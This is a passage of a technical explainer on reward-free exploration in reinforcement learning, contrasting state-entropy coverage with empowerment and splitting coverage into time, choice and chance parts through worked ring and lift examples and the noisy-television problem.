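# Broad state coverage and reliable control in reward-free exploration

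## What coverage and empowerment measure

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or a game character, learns from the results of its own actions. It usually receives a reward after each action, a number that measures how well it is doing. In reward-free exploration, the agent explores its environment without a reward or a task, and what it gathers should help with tasks specified later. Its designers therefore need another quantity for it to maximise. One candidate is coverage, which is how widely the agent's visits spread over the possible states of the environment. Another is empowerment, which is how much the agent's actions could determine what happens next. An agent can have a lot of either one without having any of the other.

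### States, actions and policies

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the standard model, the Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the square a piece occupies or the joint angles and speeds of a robot arm. At each step the agent observes the state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If they are all 0 or 1, so that each action in each state has exactly one result, the environment is deterministic.

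A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state. The policy, the transition probabilities and the starting state together determine the probability that the agent is in any given state at any later step.

### What exploration without a reward is for

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formally defines reward-free exploration in two phases. In the first, the agent runs for some number of episodes and records the states it saw and the actions it took. In the second, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data, without further contact with the environment. The same data must work for every reward function. This setup is useful because engineers often revise rewards by trial and error, and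 collecting fresh data after each revision is wasteful.

Coverage matters because the agent needs estimates of the transition probabilities to plan, and it can estimate them only for states it has visited and actions it has tried there. Since the later reward could be anywhere, a gap in the data could leave the agent without the estimates it needs.

Some gaps in coverage are harmless, though. Jin and colleagues give an example with five states, one of which no policy can reach and another of which the best policy reaches with probability one in a million. Ignoring these two states sacrifices almost no reward, because no policy could earn much in them. So they call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with at least a small probability $\delta$, and they require data only from significant states. For each pair of state and time step, their algorithm sets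 a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then runs an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. On arrival, the agent picks its action uniformly at random so that every action gets tried. The algorithm then pools all these policies and collects data by repeatedly drawing one from the pool and running it.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the resulting data contain each significant state and action at a rate at least $1/(2SAH)$ times the highest rate any policy could achieve. The number of episodes grows as $S^2A/\epsilon^2$ times a power of $H$, where $\epsilon$ is the shortfall in reward the designer will tolerate. An agent given its reward from the start needs only about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that the extra factor of $S$ is unavoidable when the data must work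 for any reward. The later algorithms reviewed in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) improved the dependence on $H$ but still scale with $S^2$.

### Coverage as entropy

That guarantee treats each state separately. For training an agent it is handier to have one number for how spread out the visits are, and the usual choice is Shannon entropy. If a random variable $X$ takes value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

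$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. A fair choice among eight states has entropy $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, which matches the three yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which state came up. Uneven choices have less. An agent that spends half its time in one state and divides the rest evenly among the other seven scores 2.40 bits. If it spends 99% of its time in the one state, it scores 0.11 bits. All three agents visit eight distinct states, so a plain count of states visited cannot tell them apart, and entropy can.

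Applying this to an agent requires a distribution over states. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, use the discounted state visitation distribution of a policy $\pi$,

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later moments count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the starting moment carries a weight of 0.1 and the tenth step after it about 0.035. There is an equivalent reading, which Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) give in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*: let the agent run, stop it after a random number of steps (nine on average, for this $\gamma$), and note where it is. The probability of finding it in state $s$ is $d_\pi(s)$.

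The maximum state entropy objective is to find the policy that maximizes $H(d_\pi)$. With $S$ states, the entropy is at most $\log_2 S$, and the agent reaches this maximum only if the environment allows it to visit every state equally often.

Finding such a policy is harder than it looks from the formula, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their state visits. Suppose one policy moves an agent two steps left along a line and another moves it two steps right. Under their average, the agent chooses left or right by coin toss at each step, so it ends where it started half the time, though neither original policy ever ends there. Hazan and colleagues show that state entropy is not concave in the policy, so simple hill-climbing on the action probabilities is not guaranteed to find the best policy. They instead mix whole policies, with the agent drawing one at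 the start of each run and following it throughout. The visits of this mixture are the weighted average of its members' visits.

The algorithm builds the mixture in rounds. In each round, it estimates how often the current mixture visits each state and sets a reward that is highest in the least visited states (roughly $-\log d_\pi(s)$). It then solves the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for that reward and adds the resulting policy to the mixture with a small weight. For a smooth objective, about $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$ rounds bring the mixture within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable value. Entropy is not smooth because its slope is infinite at a state with no visits, so the algorithm adds a small constant inside the logarithm.

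In theory, maximising state entropy serves the purpose that Jin and colleagues set out fairly well. They note that an exact maximiser has a coverage property similar to that of their own exploring policies. An approximate maximiser needs an error of order $1/S$, which by their calculation raises the sample complexity to $S^5$. But state entropy depends only on which states the agent visits, so a policy can maximise it without trying an informative action. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a three-state environment with one unknown bit in its transition probabilities and one opening action that reveals the bit. Every policy that maximises state entropy skips that action, moves to a random state that carries no information about the bit, and stays there. Because $d_\pi$ averages over many runs, the visits look well spread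 even though each run explores very little.

Newer coverage objectives mostly change which visits count or how the spread is scored. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025) point out in *SEMDICE* that many practical methods measure the entropy of the replay buffer, which stores experience from all the agent's past policies, instead of the spread of the current policy. Their method corrects for the difference. They want an evenly spread policy because it will reach a reward fairly soon, however sparse the reward is. Pratticò and colleagues address a related failure, in which an agent discovers many states during training but ends up with a policy that lingers in a small region. They minimise the probability that two independent draws from $d_\pi$ land in the same state. This is equivalent to maximising Rényi entropy of order 2, which penalises concentration more than Shannon entropy does. For the agent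 that spends half its time in one of eight states, the Rényi entropy is 1.81 bits and the Shannon entropy is 2.40.

Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, drop the discount. A discount of $\gamma$ limits the agent's outlook to roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and they see no reason for an explorer to ignore later steps. They maximise the long-run entropy over state-action pairs, assuming a deterministic environment. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, let the designer weight the pairs by importance and set a parameter that controls the objective. At one extreme, the objective matches the visits to the chosen weights overall, and at the other, it depends only on the pair with the worst coverage relative to its weight.

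These objectives are all functions of the states a policy visits and, sometimes, the actions it takes there. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a second line of work, in which the agent learns to reach every reachable state on request, with no target for the distribution of visits. That goal is closer to control, which requires another concept from information theory.

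### Mutual information

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals, on average, about another. For an action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows it,

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state when the action is unknown, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

Suppose a passenger in a lift that serves eight floors presses one of its eight buttons at random. If the lift always goes to the chosen floor, the destination is uncertain by 3 bits before the button is known and by 0 bits afterwards, so the mutual information between button and destination is 3 bits. If the lift goes to one of the eight floors at random whichever button is pressed, knowing the button removes none of the 3 bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero. If the lift goes to the chosen floor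 half the time and to one of the eight floors at random the other half, the passenger reaches the right floor 9 times in 16. Knowing the button then leaves 2.22 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.78 bits. All three lifts reach every floor equally often.

### Empowerment

The value of $I(A;S')$ depends on how the agent picks its actions. A passenger who always presses 4 reveals nothing by pressing 4, since the entropy of the destination is already zero in a working lift. To get a quantity that belongs to the situation and not to the habits of whoever is in it, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 to take the best case over all ways of choosing. This is empowerment:

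$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

In communications engineering, this maximum is called channel capacity, the most information per use that a noisy channel can carry reliably. Here the channel is the environment, its input is the action and its output is the later state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define the output as what the agent's sensors register, so an effect that the agent cannot perceive does not count. The two definitions agree when the agent observes the full state. The input can also be a sequence of $n$ actions fixed in advance, with $S'$ the state after the last one.

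In a deterministic world, an agent that can reach $N$ different outcomes has empowerment $\log_2 N$. The action determines the outcome, so $H(S' \mid A) = 0$ and only $H(S')$ is left to maximise. This entropy is highest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. The agent can always achieve this by choosing one action for each outcome, giving those actions equal probability and giving all other actions zero probability.

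Salge and colleagues describe the first setting in which empowerment was tried, a maze where the agent can step north, south, east or west or stay put. On open floor, the 25 possible two-action sequences lead to only 13 different squares, so two-step empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, they lead to 6 squares and empowerment falls to 2.58 bits. Empowerment also depends on what counts as an outcome. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version in which the outcome is the whole path and the agent may react to what it sees on the way. In a deterministic world, this version is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. On open floor, all 25 sequences trace different paths, which gives 4.64 bits.

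With noise, counting no longer works, and empowerment is usually computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions, then repeatedly raises the probability of actions whose results stand out from the average result and lowers the others, until the mutual information stops growing. The answer can still be read as a count. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states the agent can induce. By that reading, the lift that obeys half the time gives its passenger the same control as a perfect lift with 1.7 floors.

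They also computed empowerment for the taxi problem, a standard test in which a cab on a five-by-five grid picks up and delivers a passenger, and a fifth of its moves go astray at random. Over three steps, the plotted values range from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats (a nat is the unit based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), or between 5 and 16 effective successors. The centre of the grid scores high and the corners low. Squares near a waiting passenger score higher than they otherwise would, because the cab can reach the passenger and make the pickup.

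### Why the maximum matters

It may seem simpler to assume that all actions are equally likely and skip the maximisation. Jung and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong. An agent has 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them lead to state 1, and the hundredth leads to state 2. If it chooses uniformly, it ends up in state 1 with probability 0.99, and since the world is deterministic the mutual information is just the entropy of a 99-to-1 split:

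$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.056 \text{ nats}.$$

The paper rounds this to about 0.05. By that measure the agent has almost no influence, even though it can choose with certainty which of two states comes next. The maximising distribution puts probability one half on the hundredth action and splits the other half among the remaining ninety-nine in any way, which gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or exactly one bit.

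The gap can widen as the horizon grows. In a second example from the same work, one of three states is a dead end, and another offers two actions with different results. For one step from the state with two actions, uniform choice and the maximum both give two effective outcomes. Over five steps, there are 32 action sequences, most of which lead to the dead end, so uniform choice gives only 1.14 effective outcomes while the maximum still gives 2. An agent acting at random would nearly always get stuck, but its empowerment at the start reflects that it could avoid the dead end.

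### A score for states

Salge and colleagues state explicitly that the maximising distribution differs from the distribution by which an empowerment-driven agent acts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat it as a device for scoring the current state, and Viteri and colleagues as a hypothetical probe, a sequence of actions that one imagines the agent taking from its current state. The agent with 100 actions is therefore not expected to use the hundredth half the time. An agent built to seek empowerment typically computes the score of each state it could move to and takes the action that leads to the highest. Such controllers therefore have two action distributions, one for probing and one for acting, and *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) aims to remove this discrepancy. The common phrase "empowerment maximisation" is also loose, because the capacity at a state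 is already a maximum, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Training can bring the agent's behaviour closer to that maximum and steer the agent towards states where it is high.

Jung and colleagues illustrate empowerment with a goalkeeper facing a penalty. The keeper does not know where the shot will go, so the keeper stands in the middle of the goal, where every part of it is quick to reach. By this logic, the keeper has no reason to leave that spot before the kick. Salge and colleagues say for much the same reason that empowerment is not designed for exploring. It identifies good positions once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, and an agent in a good position has no reason to see the rest of the world.

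Coverage, measured here by state entropy, describes what an agent does under a particular policy, and a different policy in the same environment will usually give a different value. Empowerment describes what the agent could bring about from a given state. It is computed from that state and the transition probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the agent's actual policy. Empowerment is only one way to quantify power, and others start from the goals or rewards within the agent's reach. A passenger who stands in the working lift and never presses a button covers one floor but has 3 bits of empowerment. In the lift that runs on a lottery, the same passenger covers all eight floors but has zero empowerment. That lift is like a noisy television, an endless source of unpredictable observations whose content the agent cannot determine.

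## Time, choice and chance as sources of coverage

An obedient lift and a lift that runs on a lottery can both stop at all eight floors equally often, so a coverage score of 3 bits doesn't show where the coverage came from. For a single action, rearranging the definition of mutual information separates two sources:

$$H(S') = I(A;S') + H(S' \mid A).$$

The entropy of the next state is the sum of a choice part, which the action explains, and a chance part, which it does not. The choice and chance parts are 3 and 0 bits in the obedient lift, 0 and 3 bits in the lottery lift, and 0.78 and 2.22 bits in the lift that obeys half the time.

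The actions here follow the agent's actual policy, so the choice part can fall short of empowerment, which assumes the most informative action probabilities.

### Adding time

State entropy pools visits from many moments, so time is a third source of coverage. The hour hand of a clock passes every part of the dial equally often without any choice or chance, so all its coverage comes from combining its positions at different times.

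Suppose an observer looks at a random moment $T$, independent of everything the agent does. If moment $t$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, the state $S$ that the observer finds follows the discounted state visitation distribution. If all moments of a long run are equally likely, it follows the undiscounted one. Let $A$ now stand for the agent's whole sequence of actions, which the agent fixes in advance, possibly by rolling dice, and let every run start in the same state. Knowing the moment removes $I(T;S)$ bits of uncertainty about the state:

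$$H(S) = I(T;S) + H(S \mid T).$$

At each moment, the actions then explain some of what is left, as they did for a single action:

$$H(S \mid T) = I(A;S \mid T) + H(S \mid A,T).$$

Putting these together gives

$$H(S) = \underbrace{I(T;S)}_{\text{time}} + \underbrace{I(A;S \mid T)}_{\text{choice}} + \underbrace{H(S \mid A,T)}_{\text{chance}}.$$

The parts add up exactly to the total, and none of them can be negative. If the agent picks its actions at random, that randomness counts as choice, because it affects the state through the actions. The chance part includes only the randomness that the environment adds.

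### Three rings

Take a ring of eight states and an agent with three buttons: left, stay and right. At every step the agent presses one of them at random, each with probability 1/3. The steered ring carries out the move on the button. The drifting ring ignores the button and makes one of the three moves at random. The conveyor also ignores the button and always moves the agent one place clockwise. In the long run the agent spends an eighth of its time in each state on all three rings, but the three parts differ completely (all figures are in bits):

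| Ring | State entropy | Time part | Choice part | Chance part | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Drifting | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Conveyor | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the steered ring, the agent is about equally likely to be anywhere at any late moment, so its position can't be predicted from the moment alone, but the list of buttons pressed determines it exactly. On the conveyor, the moment determines the position and the buttons have no effect. One-step empowerment on the steered ring is $\log_2 3$ bits, because the agent can choose which of three states comes next. Over four steps it can reach all eight states, so its empowerment is 3 bits. On the other two rings, empowerment is zero at every horizon.

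These are long-run figures. Over the first eight moments, counting the start, state entropy on the steered ring is only 2.56 bits, with 0.35 bits from time and 2.21 bits from choice. Time contributes because the agent is still close to its starting point in the early moments. The conveyor already has its full 3 bits of time over the same eight moments.

The steered and drifting rings produce state trajectories with identical probabilities, since every move on either ring is equally likely to be left, stay or right. So no statistic of the states alone distinguishes the two rings, including state entropy, the number of distinct states and the time taken to see them all. Hazan and colleagues' reward for rarely visited states is also the same on both. Telling the rings apart requires the actions, because the move always matches the button on the steered ring but only a third of the time on the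 drifting ring. Holding down "stay" also works, because only the steered ring stops.

Conditioning on the actions first would be equally valid, but on the steered ring it would move nearly all of the 3 bits from choice to time. Almost any long list of random presses takes the agent through all eight states about equally often, so an observer who knows the presses but not the time can tell very little about where the agent is. Conditioning on time first suits control better, because control concerns where the agent will be at a given moment. The other order separates coverage within a run from differences between runs, such as those of an agent that walks to a random state and stays there.

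### Random walks

On the steered ring, an agent that presses buttons at random performs a random walk, while an agent that always presses "right" moves steadily clockwise. Both have 3 bits of long-run state entropy, but the clockwise agent visits every state within 7 steps, and the random agent needs 42 on average.

The figure of 42 is the sum of the average times the walk takes to reach each new state. The visited states always form an unbroken stretch. When the walk has just reached its $k$-th state, it is at one end of that stretch, with an unvisited state one place ahead and the nearest unvisited state in the other direction $k$ places behind. By the standard gambler's ruin result, a random walk takes $1 \times k$ moves on average to reach one or the other. Summing over $k$ from 1 to 7 gives 28 moves. A third of the presses are "stay", so each move takes 1.5 steps on average, and $28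 \times 1.5 = 42$.

In its first seven steps, the random walk visits 3.6 states on average, including the start, and it visits all eight in about one run in 1,100. The gap grows with the size of the ring. With 100 states, the march needs 99 steps to visit them all, while the random walk needs 7,425 on average.

State entropy reflects little of this. Over the first eight moments, the march scores 3 bits and the random walk 2.56. With a discount of 0.9, the scores are 2.96 and 2.79, and in the long run they are equal. This is because the state visitation distribution averages over moments and runs, so it doesn't distinguish the first visit to a state from the fiftieth. A designer who cares how quickly the data come in would do better to count the distinct states visited within a fixed number of steps.

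Maximising state entropy can even require the agent to move at random. Lee and colleagues restate a result of Hazan and colleagues that a policy can always achieve the maximum by looking only at the current state, but that in general this policy has to be random. Cutting the ring open into a line of eight states shows why. Without randomness or memory, the agent always makes the same move from a given state, so it ends up standing still or shuttling between two neighbours, which gives at most 1 bit of entropy. If it presses buttons at random, and stays put when it hits an end, it reaches 3 bits in the long run, but it takes 84 steps on average to see the whole line from one end. An agent that remembered its direction could sweep the line in 7 steps and then turn round.

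The march also shows a limit of the decomposition: the choice part can be zero even when the agent has complete control. The time, choice and chance parts are 3, 0 and 0 bits, the same as on the conveyor, although the marching agent could stop or turn round at any moment. The choice part is zero because a list of actions that never varies carries no information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point about an agent that pursues one known goal without randomness. Measures of this kind count the variation in actions that affects the states, and such an agent's actions do not vary.

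### Choice without an aim

A large choice part also doesn't show that the agent is trying to reach a particular state. The random walker's actions fully determine where it ends up, but it picks them at random, so it can't be directed to state 5.

To bring in aims, give the agent a label $Z$ at the start of each run, such as the number of a state to reach. The label could also select a skill. Suppose that it affects the states only through the actions, and that the agent still fixes those in advance. The label and the actions together then say no more about the state than the actions alone. Counting the label's share of that information first gives

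$$I(A;S \mid T) = I(Z;S \mid T) + I(A;S \mid Z,T).$$

The choice part splits into information from the label and variation in the actions that the label doesn't explain. For the random walker, which ignores its label, the split at a late moment is 0 bits from the label and 3 bits of unexplained variation, or 0 + 3. For an agent that goes to the labelled state and waits there, it is 3 + 0. An agent that does this in half of its runs and wanders at random in the others gets 0.78 + 2.22. The lift that obeys half the time has the same figures, but here the unreliability comes from the agent, since actions on the ring always have their intended effect.

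Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a version of this identity for whole trajectories. They call the unexplained term goal-blind influence and attribute it to exploration, noise and mixed strategies.

Empowerment measures how much control over the state the environment allows, the choice part measures how much of the variation in states the agent's actions cause, and the information from the label measures how far an aim shapes the result. At any one moment, the choice part cannot exceed empowerment, and the information from the label cannot exceed the choice part. At a late moment on the steered ring, empowerment is 3 bits for all three agents. The choice part is 0 bits for the marching agent and 3 bits for both the random walker and the agent that goes to its label. The information from the label is 3 bits for the agent that goes to its label and 0 bits for the other two.

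Methods that train skills by mutual information increase the information that the label gives about the state the agent reaches. This information shows that the label affected where the agent went, but not that the agent went to the labelled state. An agent that always goes to the state opposite the labelled one scores 3 bits, the same as an agent that always goes to the labelled one.

Random exploration can still produce data that a planner can use. The steered ring has 24 state-button pairs, each with one fixed result. Once the random walker has tried them all, a planner can use the recorded data to find a route to any state. On the drifting ring, the same agent collects equally well-spread data, but no planner can use it to find a route.

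### Actions that copy noise

So far the agent has fixed its actions in advance. Real agents observe their position as they move, which can add a lot of control. On a ring that obeys the button half the time and otherwise makes one of the three moves at random, a single press carries a third of a bit of information about the move. If the agent follows a fixed list of presses, the random moves add up until the list no longer helps predict its position, and it spends an eighth of its time in any chosen state. If it instead checks its position at every step and presses towards the chosen state, it spends 60% of its time there.

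When an agent reacts to what happens, however, mutual information can be positive even if the agent has no influence. Suppose the agent on the drifting ring first presses "stay" and then always presses the button that matches the ring's last move. The buttons still do nothing, but over eight steps the mutual information between the presses and the states is $7\log_2 3$, or 11.1 bits, because the presses record the first seven moves. At a late moment, the presses reveal everything about the agent's position except the latest move, so the three-part sum also wrongly moves 1.42 of the 3 bits from the chance part to the choice part.

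Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which variable influenced the other. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, keeps track of the order of events. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, define it for two sequences. Written for actions and states, it is

$$I(A^n \to S^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A^t; S_t \mid S^{t-1}),$$

where $A^t$ stands for the first $t$ actions and $S^{t-1}$ for the states before step $t$. Each term asks what the actions so far add to a prediction of the next state, for someone who already knows the earlier states. The copying agent's presses add nothing, since the earlier states already contain everything in them, so the directed information is zero.

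The 11.1 bits flow the other way, from states to actions. Massey's conservation law says that the two flows add up to the mutual information:

$$I(A^n;S^n) = I(A^n \to S^n) + \sum_{t=2}^{n} I(S^{t-1};A_t \mid A^{t-1}).$$

If the agent fixes its actions in advance, no information flows from states to actions, so directed information equals mutual information. This is why the earlier decomposition works for such agents. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call an agent's capacity to be shaped by its observations plasticity, and measure it by the flow of information from observations to actions. The copying agent has high plasticity but no empowerment. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, and that an agent's plasticity can be in tension with its own empowerment.

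The split by labels needs the same correction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which the states are pure noise and the agent's only action indicates whether the first state matches its goal. When the goal is equally likely to be any state, the action alone gives no information about the state, but the action and the goal together do. The two sides of the earlier identity are therefore unequal. Replacing mutual information with directed information makes the identity hold again.

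Directed information also gives a version of empowerment for agents whose actions can depend on what they have seen. Capdepuy proposed in 2011 to maximise the directed information from actions to observations, according to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026). In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani develop another measure that accounts for feedback.

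For whole trajectories, the accounting becomes

$$H(S^n) = I(A^n \to S^n) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} H(S_t \mid S^{t-1}, A^t).$$

The last term is the uncertainty that the environment adds at each step. Trajectory entropy has no time part because a trajectory already includes the time of each visit. Over eight steps, the random walk on the steered ring has 12.7 bits of trajectory entropy, all from choice. The drifting ring also has 12.7 bits, even with the copying agent, but they all come from chance. The conveyor has no trajectory entropy.

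### When directed information is not enough

Directed information can still mislead if the agent sees noise that the record of states leaves out. Suppose a weather vane shows the drifting ring's next move before the agent presses a button, and the agent presses the matching one. Each press now predicts the next state better than the earlier states do. Directed information comes to 1.58 bits per step, although the buttons remain useless.

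Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, calls this pattern a fork, where a common cause makes two variables statistically dependent even though neither affects the other. Following Judea Pearl's work on causality, he describes testing for influence by intervention. An experimenter disconnects the action from whatever normally determines it, sets it by hand and leaves the rest of the system alone. On the ring with the weather vane, the next state has the same distribution whichever button the experimenter presses, so the button has no influence on it.

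Observation can sometimes replace the experiment. If the observer also records the vane's reading $w$, and the reading accounts for the whole connection, then the effect of setting the action to $a$ is

$$P(s' \mid \text{set } a) = \sum_w P(s' \mid a, w)\,P(w).$$

This is a case of Pearl's back-door criterion, which says when adjusting for other variables is enough to estimate a causal effect. The adjustment formula needs examples of each button under each reading, and an agent that copies the vane perfectly never supplies them. If the agent made occasional mistakes, the data would show that the button makes no difference once the reading is known, but without such mistakes someone has to intervene to find this out.

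Empowerment already includes this intervention, because its definition fixes the environment's response to each action and lets the action probabilities vary freely and independently of the noise. If the response probabilities are correct, empowerment is therefore zero on the drifting ring, however closely an agent's actual presses follow the drift. Estimating those probabilities from the copying agent's data could reintroduce the error.

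### Empowerment as constrained entropy maximisation

The one-step decomposition also shows how closely coverage and empowerment are related. The choice part is $H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$, which is large when outcomes are varied but predictable from the action. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets empowerment this way, as entropy maximisation under a constraint that outcomes stay controllable. The constraint works as a penalty that subtracts any variety the actions don't explain. The same mutual information can be written as $H(A) - H(A \mid S')$, which is large when actions are varied and an observer could recognise them from their results.

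In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) also distinguish the spread of states under passive diffusion from the spread an agent can actively generate. They compare empowerment with causal entropic forcing, in which an agent acts to maximise the entropy of its future trajectories. In their modified version, the agent controls only the first action, and the calculation discards later variability that the agent can't control. They tested this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Without any reward, the agent swung the pendulum up in about 10 seconds and held it upright. An agent using ordinary empowerment did the same in about 13 seconds.

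The two objectives share a formula but aren't interchangeable. Every state of the steered ring has the same empowerment, so an agent that seeks empowerment there has no reason to move. It can stand still forever, with zero state entropy, and lose no empowerment.

The maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed in 2022, appears to do without a constraint. At each step its agent earns

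$$\alpha H(A \mid s) + \beta H(S' \mid s, A),$$

a weighted sum of the entropy of its actions and the entropy that the environment adds. Kiefer notes that a negative $\beta$ gives an approximation to empowerment, because it penalises unpredictable results. The rings show how rough the approximation can be. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = -1$ and random presses, the steered ring earns 1.58 bits per step and the drifting ring earns 0, both in agreement with empowerment. But the conveyor also earns 1.58, since the formula credits the agent for varied presses even when they change nothing. With $\beta = 0$, the default in the experiments by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, all three rings earn the same.

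Kiefer argues that the principle also relies on a hidden constraint. Its agents avoid dying because the models treat death as a state in which nothing varies, so dying forfeits all future entropy. Physically, a dead, decaying body moves towards higher entropy, which should attract an agent that valued entropy of every kind. On Kiefer's account, the agents try to survive only because the model separates their actions from the rest of the world and assumes that there is an agent there to act. The argument is strongest when $\beta$ is positive and the environment's randomness earns reward. When $\beta$ is zero, the constraint is explicit, because only the entropy of actions counts and a dead agent has none.

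## Noise in the environment and the noisy television

Randomness in the environment can increase the part of coverage due to chance without limit. A television tuned to static can show more distinct pictures than a building has rooms. An agent that maximises the entropy of what it observes will spend nearly all its time in front of the screen, even though its actions don't affect the picture.

The noisy television example is older than the entropy objectives. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2010 described an agent stuck in front of the static on a TV screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) credits the "noisy-TV problem" to a 2018 paper by Yuri Burda and colleagues. In both cases the problem was with curiosity, meaning a reward for prediction error. Entropy maximisers also have trouble with the television,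 but for a different reason.

### Surprise and entropy

A curious agent trains a model to predict its next observation and receives more reward when the prediction error is larger. A large error is meant to mark a part of the world that the agent has yet to learn. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* separates two causes of error: epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment or the sensors and does not. Prediction error mixes the two, so the agent keeps receiving as much reward for watching television static as it would for a real discovery.

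Improving the model doesn't solve this. Suppose the screen shows one of 1,024 equally likely images at every step, and the agent knows this exactly. Its surprise at each image, measured as $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave that image, is still 10 bits. Viteri and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a machine with an alarm and a randomly changing display. Even when the agent knows the display's probabilities from the start, every policy that maximises discounted surprise picks the display over the one reading that would teach it something. A curiosity reward should track the agent's ignorance, and prediction error is a poor measure of it here. Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs instead removes the attraction, because once the agent knows the odds, another image changes no belief and earns no reward.

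Entropy maximisation measures how widely an agent spreads its visits across observations, not the agent's ignorance. The 1,024 images are 1,024 different observations, so an agent that sees them all equally often has by definition spread its visits widely. Learning a perfect model of the noise does not change that score.

A television can attract an entropy maximiser even without noise. If it plays the same 1,024 frames in a fixed loop, a curious agent eventually learns to predict every frame and earns no more reward. For an entropy maximiser, the loop adds 10 bits of state entropy in the long run, the same as static, just as the conveyor has the same 3 bits as the drifting ring. The only difference is that these bits belong to the time part of the entropy instead of the chance part.

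Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, is partly resistant to the noisy television. The agent trains one neural network to reproduce the output of a second network, whose weights are random and never change. The agent's reward is the error, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they recur. An RND agent should therefore stop watching a television with 1,024 images once it has seen each often enough, but keep watching one with more images than it could see during training.

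Current entropy methods still have this weakness. Adamczyk and colleagues write that their 2026 algorithm is not well suited to noisy televisions because it solves the maximum entropy problem. They suggest that handling noisy televisions may require a more information-theoretic reward.

### The entropy of what the agent sees

Separating where the agent is from what it sees helps to work out how strong the attraction is. Let $S$ be the underlying state, such as the floor of a building, and let $O$ be the observation, such as the image from a camera. The same floor can produce many images. Fickinger and colleagues assume that no observation can come from two different states, so the observation always determines the state. An environment with this property is called a block Markov decision process.

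Let $\mu_i$ be the share of visits that go to state $i$, and let $h_i$ be the emission entropy of that state, which is the entropy of the images it produces. Fickinger and colleagues show that

$$H(O) = H(S) + \sum_i \mu_i h_i.$$

Observation entropy equals state entropy plus average emission entropy. An image $o$ that belongs to state $i$ appears with probability $\mu_i\,p(o \mid i)$, so its surprise is $-\log \mu_i - \log p(o \mid i)$. Averaged over all images, the first term gives the state entropy and the second gives the average emission entropy.

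If different states can produce the same image, the sum overshoots. The exact relation is then

$$H(O) = H(S) + H(O \mid S) - H(S \mid O),$$

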